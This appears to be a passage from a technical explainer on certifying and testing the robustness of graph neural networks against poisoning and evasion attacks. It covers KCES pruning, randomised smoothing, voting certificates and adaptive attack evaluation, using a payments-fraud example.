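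KCES scores each edge by the absolute change in GKC when that edge is removed, then prunes the edges with the highest scores. For example, two accounts from different groups, labelled 1 and −1, have a GKC of 4.2 when the similarity of their averaged features is 0.1. If a fake edge mixes their features and raises the similarity to 0.9, GKC rises to 17.5, so the edge scores 13.2. A genuine edge that raises the similarity of two accounts in the same group by the same amount lowers GKC from 3.8 to 2.3, so it scores 1.5. Because the score ignores the direction of the change, heavy pruning could also remove useful edges.

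Jia and colleagues tested the filters against several poisoning attacks. The table shows accuracy before and after Metattack, with a budget of 25% of the edges. The largest graph, Flickr, has more than 100,000 edges.

| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 83.7% → 53.1% | 85.7% → 46.1% | 56.2% → 36.9% |
| Pro-GNN | 85.2% → 63.4% | 85.2% → 72.1% | 54.7% → 65.1% |
| Low-rank filter | 78.2% → 61.9% | 84.5% → 82.8% | 60.5% → 59.1% |
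| Jaccard filter | 82.7% → 75.3% | 86.2% → 84.2% | 74.0% → 74.9% |
| GNNGuard | 78.9% → 70.8% | 84.5% → 83.4% | 74.3% → 75.1% |
| KCES | 84.0% → 83.0% | 86.2% → 86.5% | 76.3% → 76.6% |

On Flickr, MINMAX, a relative of PGD, did even more damage to the GCN, cutting its accuracy to 14.6%. KCES kept 76.9%.

KCES did best after every attack in this table, but the results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. On Flickr, it raised accuracy by 20 points even without an attack, which suggests that the original links were mostly unhelpful. In one PubMed experiment, the researchers pruned 75% of the edges. A comparison with a network that ignores edges would show how much the remaining edges contribute.

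Metattack is also unusually easy to undo. Jia and colleagues found that removing more than half of the edges at random could improve accuracy after the attack, and random sparsification also helped in Wu and colleagues' tests. KCES did better than random removal, so its scores identify harmful edges. But these tests applied the filter after the attack was finished, and an attacker who knew about KCES could look for harmful edges with low scores.

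KCES may also be hard to use on larger graphs. It avoids training, but $H$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, and the basic algorithm recomputes $H$ and its inverse for every edge.

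## Proving that a prediction withstands all permitted changes

If an attack designed against KCES failed, this wouldn't prove that KCES is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Adversarial accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on a model's true robustness. For example, one network's accuracy on the botnet data fell from 40.8% to 0% when MOEVA searched for longer. A certificate gives a lower limit, because it proves that no change within a stated set alters a prediction.

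Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 accounts correctly, an attack changes 30 of those 90 predictions, and a certificate covers 35 of the other 60. The number of correct predictions that no permitted attack can change is then between 35 and 60. The attack did not change the remaining 25, but they have not been proven robust either. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, describe the robustness of such predictions as "merely unknown".

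A certificate shows that a prediction will stay the same, but the prediction may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are both correct and certified.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose predictions can be certified. It makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the base classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The winning class's share of the vote determines how many changes the prediction is guaranteed to withstand.

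The simplest version only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each of account A's transfers with probability 0.8. A's value is 0.9 in the copies with no transfers, 0.6 with B alone, 0.75 with C alone and 0.6 with both. All are above 0.5, so every copy counts as a vote to flag A.

Now A's owner sends €1 to D. In 80% of the new copies, the random deletion removes this transfer and leaves a copy that could have come from the original graph. These copies still vote to flag A, whatever happens in the other 20%. In general, if a class had a share $p$ of the votes and the attacker adds $r$ edges, its new share is at least

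$$p \cdot p_-^{\,r},$$

where $p_-$ is the probability of deleting an edge. With $p = 1$ and $p_- = 0.8$, the flag keeps at least 64% of the votes after two new transfers and 51% after three. The company's specification allows two new contacts a month, so a month's attack can't remove the flag. Four transfers to accounts like D would remove it, because only 41% of the copies would lose all four.

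The drawback of this protection is that A has no transfers in 64% of the copies, so the model bases its prediction mostly on A's own risk score. Any base model can be used, including one that uses the Soft Median, but it has to work on very sparse copies, so researchers usually train it on random copies too.

The same noise gives a stronger guarantee against deleted edges. If the attacker deletes $r$ edges, the share of votes against the winning class can rise from $1-p$ to at most $(1-p)/p_-^{\,r}$. With $p = 0.99$, this bound stays below half for up to 17 deletions.

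Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, point out that this also helps against added edges. A company's observed graph may already contain fake transfers, and deleting them would restore the clean graph. If the model classifies an account as honest in 99% of the copies of the observed graph, the company knows that no set of 17 fake transfers caused that result.

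### Why sparse graphs need two probabilities

Adding random edges to the copies can strengthen the guarantee against an attacker who adds edges, because a fake edge matters less if many copies of the clean graph already contain it by chance. Suppose smoothing adds each missing edge with probability 0.2 and deletes each existing one with probability 0.6. The transfer from A to D then appears in 20% of the copies before the attack and in 40% after the attacker adds it.

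If 90% of the copies voted to flag A before the attack, then in the worst case these votes came from all the copies without the transfer and half of those with it. The share after the attack is then $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$.

For larger attacks, Bojchevski and colleagues group the copies by $q$, the number of attacked edges that the noise flips in the original graph. If the attacker adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$, a copy in group $q$ is more or less likely before the attack than after it by a factor of

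$$u^{\,q-r_d}\; w^{\,q-r_a}, \qquad u = \frac{p_+}{1-p_-}, \quad w = \frac{p_-}{1-p_+},$$

where $p_+$ is the probability of adding an edge. The worst case assigns the winning votes to the groups with the highest factors first. There are only $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, however large the graph is. On a set of photographs, this calculation took 2.5 milliseconds and gave the same guarantees as an earlier method that took four days.

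Earlier methods used the same probability for adding and deleting edges, which doesn't work for sparse graphs. On Cora-ML, flipping each entry of the adjacency matrix with a probability of 0.01 would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per paper, whereas the average paper has six. For the payments company's million accounts, the same 0.01 probability would add about 10,000 random contacts per account.

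Word features are sparse too. The table shows how many feature changes smoothing could certify for a GCN, averaged over the nodes.

| Chance of deleting a feature | Chance of adding one | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

### What 100,000 copies cost

Nobody can classify every possible copy, so smoothing estimates the vote from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If all 1,000 sampled copies agree, one can be 99% confident that the true share is at least 99.5%. If all 100,000 agree in a larger sample, the limit rises to 99.995%. When the noise deletes each edge with a probability of 0.8, the larger sample raises the number of certified deletions from 21 to 41.

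At one second per copy, 100,000 copies take about 28 hours. But each pass classifies every node, so a graph of a million accounts takes a tenth of a second per account. Small graphs are much quicker, and Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the test nodes in Cora-ML in under 25 minutes using a million copies.

The company would have to repeat the calculation as new transfers arrived. The 99% confidence also applies to each account separately, so up to about 10,000 of a million certificates could be invalid.

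### Collective certificates: one budget for all nodes

Certifying nodes one at a time is too pessimistic about global attacks, because it lets the attacker use a different altered graph against each node. Suppose six accounts are far apart in the graph, and each prediction is certified to withstand two feature changes in the account's neighbourhood. If the attacker can make five changes in total, none of the certificates covers that many. But flipping a prediction takes at least three changes near that account, so the attacker can flip at most one of the six.

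Schuchardt and colleagues generalise this argument. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$, let $\psi_{nm}$ be 1 if node $m$ can influence node $n$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes that node $n$'s own certificate doesn't cover. The attacker can flip at most

$$\max_{b,\,t} \sum_n t_n \quad\text{where}\quad \sum_m \psi_{nm} b_m \ge p_n t_n \;\text{ and }\; \sum_m b_m \le r$$

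predictions with a budget of $r$. Each $t_n$ is 1 if the prediction for node $n$ might change and 0 otherwise. Allowing fractions makes this a linear program, which is much faster to solve. The result is still a valid proof because fractions only give the attacker more freedom.

On Citeseer, the average certified budget for feature deletions rose from 7 to 352, and each certificate took 0.29 seconds. This budget covers the whole graph of 2,110 papers, not each paper individually, so it amounts to about one deleted word for every six papers.

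The method barely helps against added edges, since a new edge can bring any node into any neighbourhood. Schuchardt and colleagues say that added edges are less relevant in practice, but the payments company's attacker can only add edges.

### Voting certificates: splitting the graph into parts

Voting certificates split the graph into parts instead of adding noise. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the two account numbers on an edge into the number of a part. Each edge belongs to exactly one part, so changing an edge can change only one part's vote. If the leading class has $c_a$ votes and the next has $c_b$, the prediction withstands

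$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed edges, where $\tau$ is 1 if the leading class would lose a tie and 0 otherwise. With 20 votes for "fraud" and 10 for "honest", an account's flag withstands four or five changes. This guarantee is certain because it doesn't rely on random samples.

A fake account with 100 links could still change up to 100 votes. Li and Wang's second version therefore replaces each link with two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same part. A fake account can then influence other accounts in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, however many links it has. The same limit applies if an attacker hijacks C and edits its record.

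Guaranteeing a prediction against more changes requires splitting the graph into more parts, so each part contains fewer edges. Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy against 200 changes, which requires at least 400 parts. Even in the densest of their four smaller node-classification graphs, the average node has only 72 edges, or about one for every six parts. The base model must therefore rely mostly on each node's own features. As with adversarial training, the company should compare the model's accuracy with that of a model that ignores edges.

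Li and Wang also tested their method on Amazon2M, a graph of 2.4 million products. With 80 parts, its accuracy without an attack was 68%, compared with 72% for an ordinary GNN. Testing took 107 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the ordinary GNN. On PubMed, testing took 45 seconds, while a smoothing defence against node injection took almost 17 hours.

These certificates cover evasion. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the idea to poisoning by splitting the training graphs as well and training a separate classifier on each set of parts.

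### Repairing the copies before the vote

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the loss of accuracy by removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between similar ones before the base model classifies each copy. The original proof still applies because this repair step and the base model together count as one classifier.

The table gives results from their tests, with and without this repair.

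| Method | Graph | Nodes | Budget | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Citeseer | 2,110 | 20 added edges | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Smoothing with repair | Citeseer | 2,110 | 20 added edges | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Voting by edge | Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7 edges | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Voting by edge, with repair | Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7 edges | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| Voting by edge | Amazon2M | 2,449,029 | 30 edges | 84.2% | 83.0% |
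| Voting by node | Amazon2M | 2,449,029 | 30 edges or nodes | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The first row shows that a prediction can be certified as robust and still be useless. The noise gave each paper about 420 random links, and accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing among six classes. The model probably gave almost every paper the same label regardless of its links.

Repair clearly helped, but accuracy on Citeseer was the same with 20 added links as with no attack. This suggests that the repaired model relies mainly on features, which the attacker in this test couldn't change. The average paper has fewer than four links, so adding 20 might also change its correct class. The certificate would then guarantee over-robustness.

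The Amazon2M results are hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues say they used Li and Wang's set-up, but the accuracy they report without an attack is about 16 points higher than Li and Wang's.

Lai and colleagues also discard votes in which the base model has low confidence, which raises certified accuracy on Citeseer to 72.6%. The proof for this step looks doubtful. Suppose the noise deletes edges with probability 0.8, the filter discards half the votes on the clean graph, and all the remaining votes are for "fraud". After an attacker adds two edges, 36% of the noisy copies contain at least one of them. If these copies all vote "honest" with high confidence, they outnumber the 32% that still vote "fraud". But the theorem as stated would certify the prediction, because it starts from a 100% share for "fraud".

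### Certificates for records and tree ensembles

Smoothing also works for categorical columns, where it randomly replaces some values with other categories instead of flipping edges. If it keeps a customer's employment status 60% of the time and picks each of the other two statuses 20% of the time, a class with 85% of the votes keeps at least 55% after the attacker changes the status.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, give certificates that cover numerical and categorical columns together. A decision stump is a tree with a single test, so it uses only one column. Their method can therefore compute the smoothed vote exactly by adding the columns' contributions one at a time.

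For example, suppose under random noise the income stump adds 1 point with probability 0.7 and otherwise subtracts 1, while the employment stump adds 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracts 1. The total is 2 with probability 0.56, 0 with probability 0.38 and −2 with probability 0.06. Because these probabilities can be calculated without sampling, the guarantee is certain.

Horváth and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy than earlier methods for tree-based models. But their calculation doesn't directly apply to the deeper trees in XGBoost, which test several columns in sequence.

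The payments company may not need any of these methods for its customer table. Its specification allows each customer 10,001 different incomes with each of two employment statuses and 3,001 with the third, which makes 23,003 possible records. Running the model on all of them shows exactly whether the prediction can change, and this works for any kind of model, including XGBoost. It stops being practical when the attacker can change many columns or choose among billions of pairs of transfers.

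### Which permitted changes have certificates

| Permitted change | Available certificate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting edges | Smoothing, collective certificates, voting | The model sees much sparser graphs |
| Adding edges | Smoothing, voting | Collective certificates barely help |
| Editing node features | Smoothing, collective certificates, voting | Voting by edge counts every link of an edited node |
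| Adding fake nodes | Voting by node | Each part contains few links |
| Edges, features and fake nodes together | Voting | All changes share one budget |
| Editing a mixed-type record | Smoothed stumps, or trying every record | Stumps are simple, and trying every record works only for small sets |
| Editing foreign keys | None of these directly | The company has to translate the edit into changes to a graph |

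A certificate that covers a set of changes also covers every subset of them, so a company can often use a certificate designed for a different attacker. For example, if the graph has a node for each row, redirecting a foreign key deletes one edge and adds another. This can change at most two votes when the company splits the graph by edge. Updating the row's other columns could change more votes, up to one for each of the row's links.

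Splitting by edge should also work for models that use meta-paths, because a changed edge affects only one part, whichever model is used. In the marketplace, F's purchase of the phone cable would then change at most one vote, even though it adds 97 neighbours. It is still unclear how accurate such a model would be when each part contains only a fraction of the purchases.

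## Testing whether a defence works

Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them is that attacks fail. This evidence is only as good as the strongest attack tested, and someone who has just built a defence has little reason to look hard for an attack that breaks it.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) categorised 49 papers that propose robust GNNs and found that this research almost never uses adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific defence. They built such attacks for seven well-known defences. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a much larger comparison of seven attacks on six graphs, which took 453,461 training runs. Together, the two studies suggest the test procedure that the headings below follow in order.

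### Fix the feasible set and tune the undefended model

The tester should settle the rules and the range of attack budgets before running any attack, because a tester who has seen the results may be tempted to pick the budget that makes the defence look best. The rules should say whether the attacker can delete edges as well as add them, whether the attacker has one target or many, and whether the model retrains on the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defence against local and global attacks, each before and after training.

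The next step is to tune the undefended model as carefully as the defended one. If a GCN is badly tuned, a defence may beat it for that reason alone. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both to improve robustness without losing accuracy on clean data. Their GCN became substantially more robust with 64 hidden units instead of the usual 16 and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training.

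Tuning models for clean accuracy alone isn't enough. Ngo and colleagues did this for every model, which took 354,501 of their training runs, and compared the results with those for fixed settings. Tuning changed the share of targets that an attack fooled by between −16.4 and +19.1 percentage points, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. The tuned models were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to fool on PubMed.

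### Choose the targets

The result of a local attack depends heavily on which nodes it targets. Many studies copy Nettack's selection of 40 correctly classified nodes: the 10 with the largest classification margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. Most nodes in a citation network have few links, so this selection contains few well-connected nodes.

Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets instead, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest. The table shows how often three of the strongest attacks fooled undefended models for targets with different numbers of links.

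| Links | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

When the attacker can make only a fixed number of changes, well-connected nodes are harder to attack because each false neighbour has a smaller share of the average. They aren't safer if the attacker's budget grows with the number of links. When Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed the attacker as many changes as the target had links, the attacks fooled the model equally often on nodes with one link and nodes with five. A fraudster pays for each transfer, however, so a fixed budget is more realistic for the payments company, and its busiest accounts are harder to disguise.

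Choosing target nodes by degree (their number of links) lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 15.0 points on PubMed. PR-BCD's success rate against a GCN on PubMed, with a budget of three edges, fell by 26.3 points. Because success rates fall more for some attacks than for others, the choice of targets can change which attack looks strongest. A tester should therefore report results separately for nodes with few links and nodes with many.

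### Run a trivial baseline

An elaborate attack should do more damage than a crude one. Ngo and colleagues designed a crude attack called L1D-RND, which needs no gradients and no surrogate model. For each change, it tosses a coin:

- **Heads:** it draws a random sample of nodes that aren't linked to the target, and links the target to the one with the most edges.
- **Tails:** it draws a random sample of the target's neighbours and scores each by adding up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and everything linked to it. It then cuts the link to the neighbour with the highest score.

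The table shows the share of targets misclassified after one edge change, without retraining. The targets were all classified correctly beforehand.

| Graph | Model | L1D-RND | Nettack | SGA | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.2% | 29.6% | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| PubMed | GCN | 10.9% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 29.6% |
| PubMed | GNNGuard | 6.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

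L1D-RND, a crude attack, did less than half as much damage as PR-BCD against the GCN, but it attacked 50 targets on Cora in 0.17 seconds, while PR-BCD took 159 seconds. Against GNNGuard, L1D-RND was nearly as effective as PR-BCD on Cora and more effective on PubMed. It was also the strongest attack in 19 of 45 tests of defended models without retraining, and in 26 of 30 tests of GRAND, a defence that randomly hides node features during training.

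Ngo and colleagues conclude that the elaborate attacks may offer less than their designers claim. But the results also give reason to doubt the defences. Nettack, SGA and PR-BCD used an undefended surrogate to choose which edges to change, so GNNGuard probably removed many of their changes. A gradient attack that does worse than a crude one is failing, and a better gradient attack would probably show the defence to be weaker.

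Tuning also weakened the baseline attack, L1D-RND, cutting its success rate on GraphSAGE (the model of Hamilton and colleagues) and GIN, another common GNN, by 9.2 points and moving it down the ranking of seven attacks by an average of 2.7 places. With fixed settings, this crude attack would have looked much more competitive.

A similar baseline for tables could swap one random category in each record, since most of the attacks in *TabAttackBench* rarely changed categories.

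### Transfer attacks from other models

Attacks built for other models take little effort to try, and some are already available. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their strongest attacks as a unit test, the software term for a quick check that every new component has to pass. Researchers can run a new defence on each graph. If even one graph removes the defence's advantage over an undefended GCN, they have shown, without designing a new attack, that the defence isn't robust in the worst case.

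Attacks built for Pro-GNN transferred particularly well to other models. However, passing the test proves little, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a model did more damage than any attack transferred from another. The researchers also point out that the low-rank filter, the weakest of the seven defences, would have partly passed the test if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it.

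### Design an attack against the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues chose their seven defences before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited of each type. Their method for attacking a defence has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates, such as whether it filters edges or changes the training.
2. Probe for obvious weaknesses. For a single target, one can try every edge change near it, keep the best and repeat. This brute-force search often beat the gradient attacks.
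3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model. For poisoning, compute the gradient through the training process, so that the attack accounts for retraining.
4. Repair the gradients. If part of the defence blocks them or makes them unstable, replace or remove that part while searching for an attack.
5. Use a loss that doesn't waste the budget on nodes the model already gets wrong, such as the tanh margin.
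6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size.

The complete defence is restored for the final measurement. The table shows the main adaptations, including the one for RobustGCN, which represents each node by a mean and a variance and gives less weight to uncertain features.

| Defence | How the attack adapted |
|---|---|
| Jaccard filter | Considered only edges that the filter would keep |
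| Low-rank filter | Weighted each edge by how much of it the filter would keep |
| Pro-GNN | Left out the low-rank term and used several trained copies |
| GNNGuard | Kept gradients for filtered edges and stabilised a division by very small numbers |
| GRAND | Used the same random choices in every round and started from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| RobustGCN | Needed only an ordinary gradient attack, with a small numerical fix for poisoning |
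| Soft Median with PageRank | Measured distances to all nodes, so that missing edges had gradients too |

The low-rank filter shows how this works in detail. Its gradients are very unstable, so the researchers replaced it with an approximation. Let $v_1, \dots, v_r$ be the patterns that the filter keeps, and let $P = \sum_k v_k v_k^{\top}$. The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ measures how strongly these patterns involve node $i$. For a set of edge changes $\delta A$, the approximation is

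$$\text{filter}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{filter}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The clean graph's filtered version stays fixed, so the attack needs gradients only for the simple second term.

Suppose two shops have 50 customers each, and there are no other payments. Four patterns describe this graph exactly, and $P_{ii}$ is 1 for each shop and 0.02 for each customer. The filter would remove nearly all of a false edge between two customers, because its weight is 0.02, but would keep all of a false edge between the shops, because its weight is 1. The real attacks also connected nodes with very many links.

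By changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML, or about 100 edges, this attack reduced the low-rank filter's accuracy to below 24%. The attacker could use the filter to identify which false edges would work, even though it had seemed to remove such edges.

Pro-GNN was harder to attack. The first successful perturbations worked only if the model was retrained with the same random seed, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The researchers therefore trained several copies with different seeds and picked one at random for each attack step, so that the attack had to work on all of them.

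Across all seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by about 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN, where robustness is the area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported.

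This is strong evidence against the usual way of testing defences, though it comes from two graphs with fewer than 2,500 nodes each. The study also left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to simulate many attacks within each training run. The comparison with the GCN may overstate how much the defences help, since researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs and far less time attacking each defence.

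In some cases, a first working attack took little time, with half an hour for the Jaccard filter and three days for the low-rank filter. It seems reasonable to expect anyone proposing a defence to spend that long trying to break it.

### Raise the budget until accuracy collapses

Accuracy can drop suddenly just beyond the tested budget, so the tester should plot accuracy against budget. At each budget, the curve should show the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved with that budget or a smaller one. Otherwise, accuracy can seem to recover as the budget grows, as it did when CAA had a larger budget on the loan data.

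For global attacks, a natural place to stop is the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Beyond that point, it would be better to throw the graph away. Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise the curve by the area above this line:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a$ is the accuracy without edges and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two meet. They then scale the result so that a perfect model scores 100%.

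Suppose the network without edges is 60% accurate. One model starts at 80% and falls in a straight line to 60% when the attacker changes 10% of the edges, so the area between its curve and the 60% line, before scaling, is $\frac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 10 = 100$. Another starts at 76% and falls in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 15%, which gives 120. The second model has the better score, but the first is more accurate at every budget below about 4%. The curve is therefore more useful than the score to a company that expects small attacks.

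If accuracy never collapses under attack, the model may have memorised its test labels or stopped using the graph. Ngo and colleagues found an extreme case of the latter on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages usually belong to different classes. No attack succeeded against the defence GNNGuard on any target at any budget, because GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph.

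### Report validity, cost and variation

For tables, the report should state what share of the altered records obey the rules, and count invalid records as failed attacks only after the attack has searched among valid ones. For graphs, it should state how many edges the attack added and how many it deleted. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deletions were especially useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median. The payments company's attacker can't delete transfers, so these defences might do somewhat better against that attacker than they did in those tests.

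The report should also give running times and memory use, and mark any attack that didn't finish, because an empty cell in a results table means the attack's strength is unknown. On ogbn-arxiv, Nettack took about 21 minutes per target for a single edge, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets.

Finally, the tests should use several splits of the data into training, validation and test nodes. Ngo and colleagues used five splits, with three runs on each, for all but the largest graph. On Chameleon, L1D-RND fooled the GCN on 21.9% of targets with one edge, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points, so a single split could have made the attack look ineffective or highly effective.

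### Why GNNGuard looks strong in one study and weak in the other

GNNGuard was the best defence that Ngo and colleagues tested on graphs where linked nodes tend to be alike. Attacks that changed one edge, with no retraining, fooled it on an average of 5.0% of targets. But GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept an advantage in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the defence. Ngo and colleagues studied what happens when neither side knows the other's methods, so they excluded attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They did run a version of PR-BCD directly on defended models, and it did about as well as the version that used a surrogate model. But running a gradient attack directly on a defended model isn't an adequate test if part of the defence blocks the gradients.

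For the payments company, the benchmark is a fair guide to how well its filter would work against a fraudster who doesn't know about it. The adaptive tests show what could happen once an employee leaks the design or fraudsters learn by trial and error which transfers the filter ignores.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the graph and on how the attack is set up. Nettack was the best attack overall on the citation networks, but on Squirrel, another Wikipedia network, it fooled the GCN on 1.9% of targets with one edge, while PR-BCD fooled it on 69.9%. On ogbn-arxiv, SGA fooled the GCN on 36.7% of targets with one edge and PR-BCD on 23.3%. Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD stronger than SGA on the same graph, but their version of PR-BCD attacked the model directly and had a larger budget.

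### How scale weakens the test

The strongest attacks are often the first to be left out of tests as graphs grow. On ogbn-arxiv, the benchmark has complete results for only three of its seven attacks, on two undefended models and one data split. PGD and a simpler gradient attack, FGA, ran out of memory.

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that generates extra labelled nodes with links to the existing graph, then trains an ordinary or robust GNN on the enlarged graph. An edge-selection step is meant to stop the generator from copying false links.

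In tests on four small graphs, Metattack changed 25% of the edges. Adding RGDM to SG-GSR, an existing defence, raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These gains are small but fairly reliable, because each run compared both models on the same altered graph. But some of the benefit may have little to do with attacks, since on PubMed RGDM added 2.6 points on the clean graph and only 1.4 under attack.

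Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of Metattack that knew the generator and could change the new nodes' links. Under this attack, SG-GSR was 74.5% accurate on Cora without RGDM and 76.9% with it. They rightly say that this doesn't prove immunity to other adaptive attacks.

The test of edge selection on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit used an improved version of DICE at a rate of 20%. DICE is a simple heuristic that deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes. It needs no gradients, so it runs easily on large graphs, whereas the usual form of Metattack needs a gradient for every pair of nodes and probably wouldn't have fitted in memory. Edge selection added 0.87 points on ogbn-arxiv and 0.99 on Reddit.

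This result supports only the claims that the method runs on graphs of this size and that one of its parts helps slightly against a heuristic attack. It provides little evidence about how the method would perform against a determined attacker. Stronger attacks can be far more effective than heuristics, as Nettack was compared with random edges on Cora ML. The 0.87 and 0.99 points are also differences between two versions of RGDM, so they don't show how much better the full method is than no defence.

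A stronger test was possible on ogbn-arxiv, where Mujkanovic and colleagues used PR-BCD to attack a filter that removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. The filter offered some protection against a transferred attack, but did slightly worse than an ordinary GCN once they adapted the attack to it. This was a single run on a simple defence, and a generator like RGDM would be harder to attack. Still, a graph's size no longer justifies testing a defence only with heuristics.

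### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A direct attack does less damage than a transferred or random one | The defence blocks the gradients | Replace the blocking part during the search, and try an attack without gradients |
| Accuracy rises with the budget | The search gets stuck | Restart it from several points and keep the best attack from smaller budgets |
| No budget does any damage | The model ignores the graph, has deleted it or has memorised labels | Count the remaining edges, compare with a network that ignores edges, and test on new nodes |
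| The undefended model has default settings | A weak baseline | Tune both models for robustness |
| The gain is as large without an attack | The defence improves accuracy in general | Compare the gains on clean and attacked data |
| The gain varies widely between splits | Chance | Compare both models on the same splits and report the spread |
| All the targets have few links | The test exaggerates the attacks | Report results by number of links |
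| Many changes break the rules | The feasible set is too large | Repeat the search with the rules in force |
| Large graphs face only a heuristic | Stronger attacks didn't fit in memory | Use PR-BCD, or attack a few targets directly |

### Checking an invented defence report

Suppose a vendor offers the payments company a filter that removes suspicious transfers from its graph. The vendor's report says that an attack on 5% of the transfers cuts a GCN's accuracy from 85% to 65%, but cuts the filtered model's accuracy only from 84% to 81%. The attack was built for the GCN, and 30% of the attack's changes were deletions. The GCN used default settings. A direct gradient attack left the filtered model at 83%, and adding random transfers left it at 82%. The vendor used only one data split. A network that ignores transfers is 70% accurate.

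The clearest problem is that the direct attack did the least damage despite having the most information, so the filter is probably blocking its gradients. The company repeats the test, correcting one fault at a time and averaging the results over five splits.

| Test | GCN | With the filter | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's report | 65% | 81% | 16 points |
| After tuning the GCN | 71% | 81% | 10 points |
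| After also forbidding deletions | 74% | 82% | 8 points |
| After also adapting the attack to the filter | 74% | 76% | 2 points |

In the last test, the filter's advantage on the five splits is 5, 3, −1, 4 and −1 points. The average is 2 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the gain could easily be due to chance. When the company raises the budget, the GCN falls to the 70% line once 7% of the transfers are changed, and the filtered model falls to it once 8% are changed.

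The filter might still be worth having against fraudsters who don't know about it, because it has an 8-point advantage under the transferred attack. The company would have to weigh that advantage against the price and the one point of accuracy lost on clean data, and consider how long it could keep the design secret.
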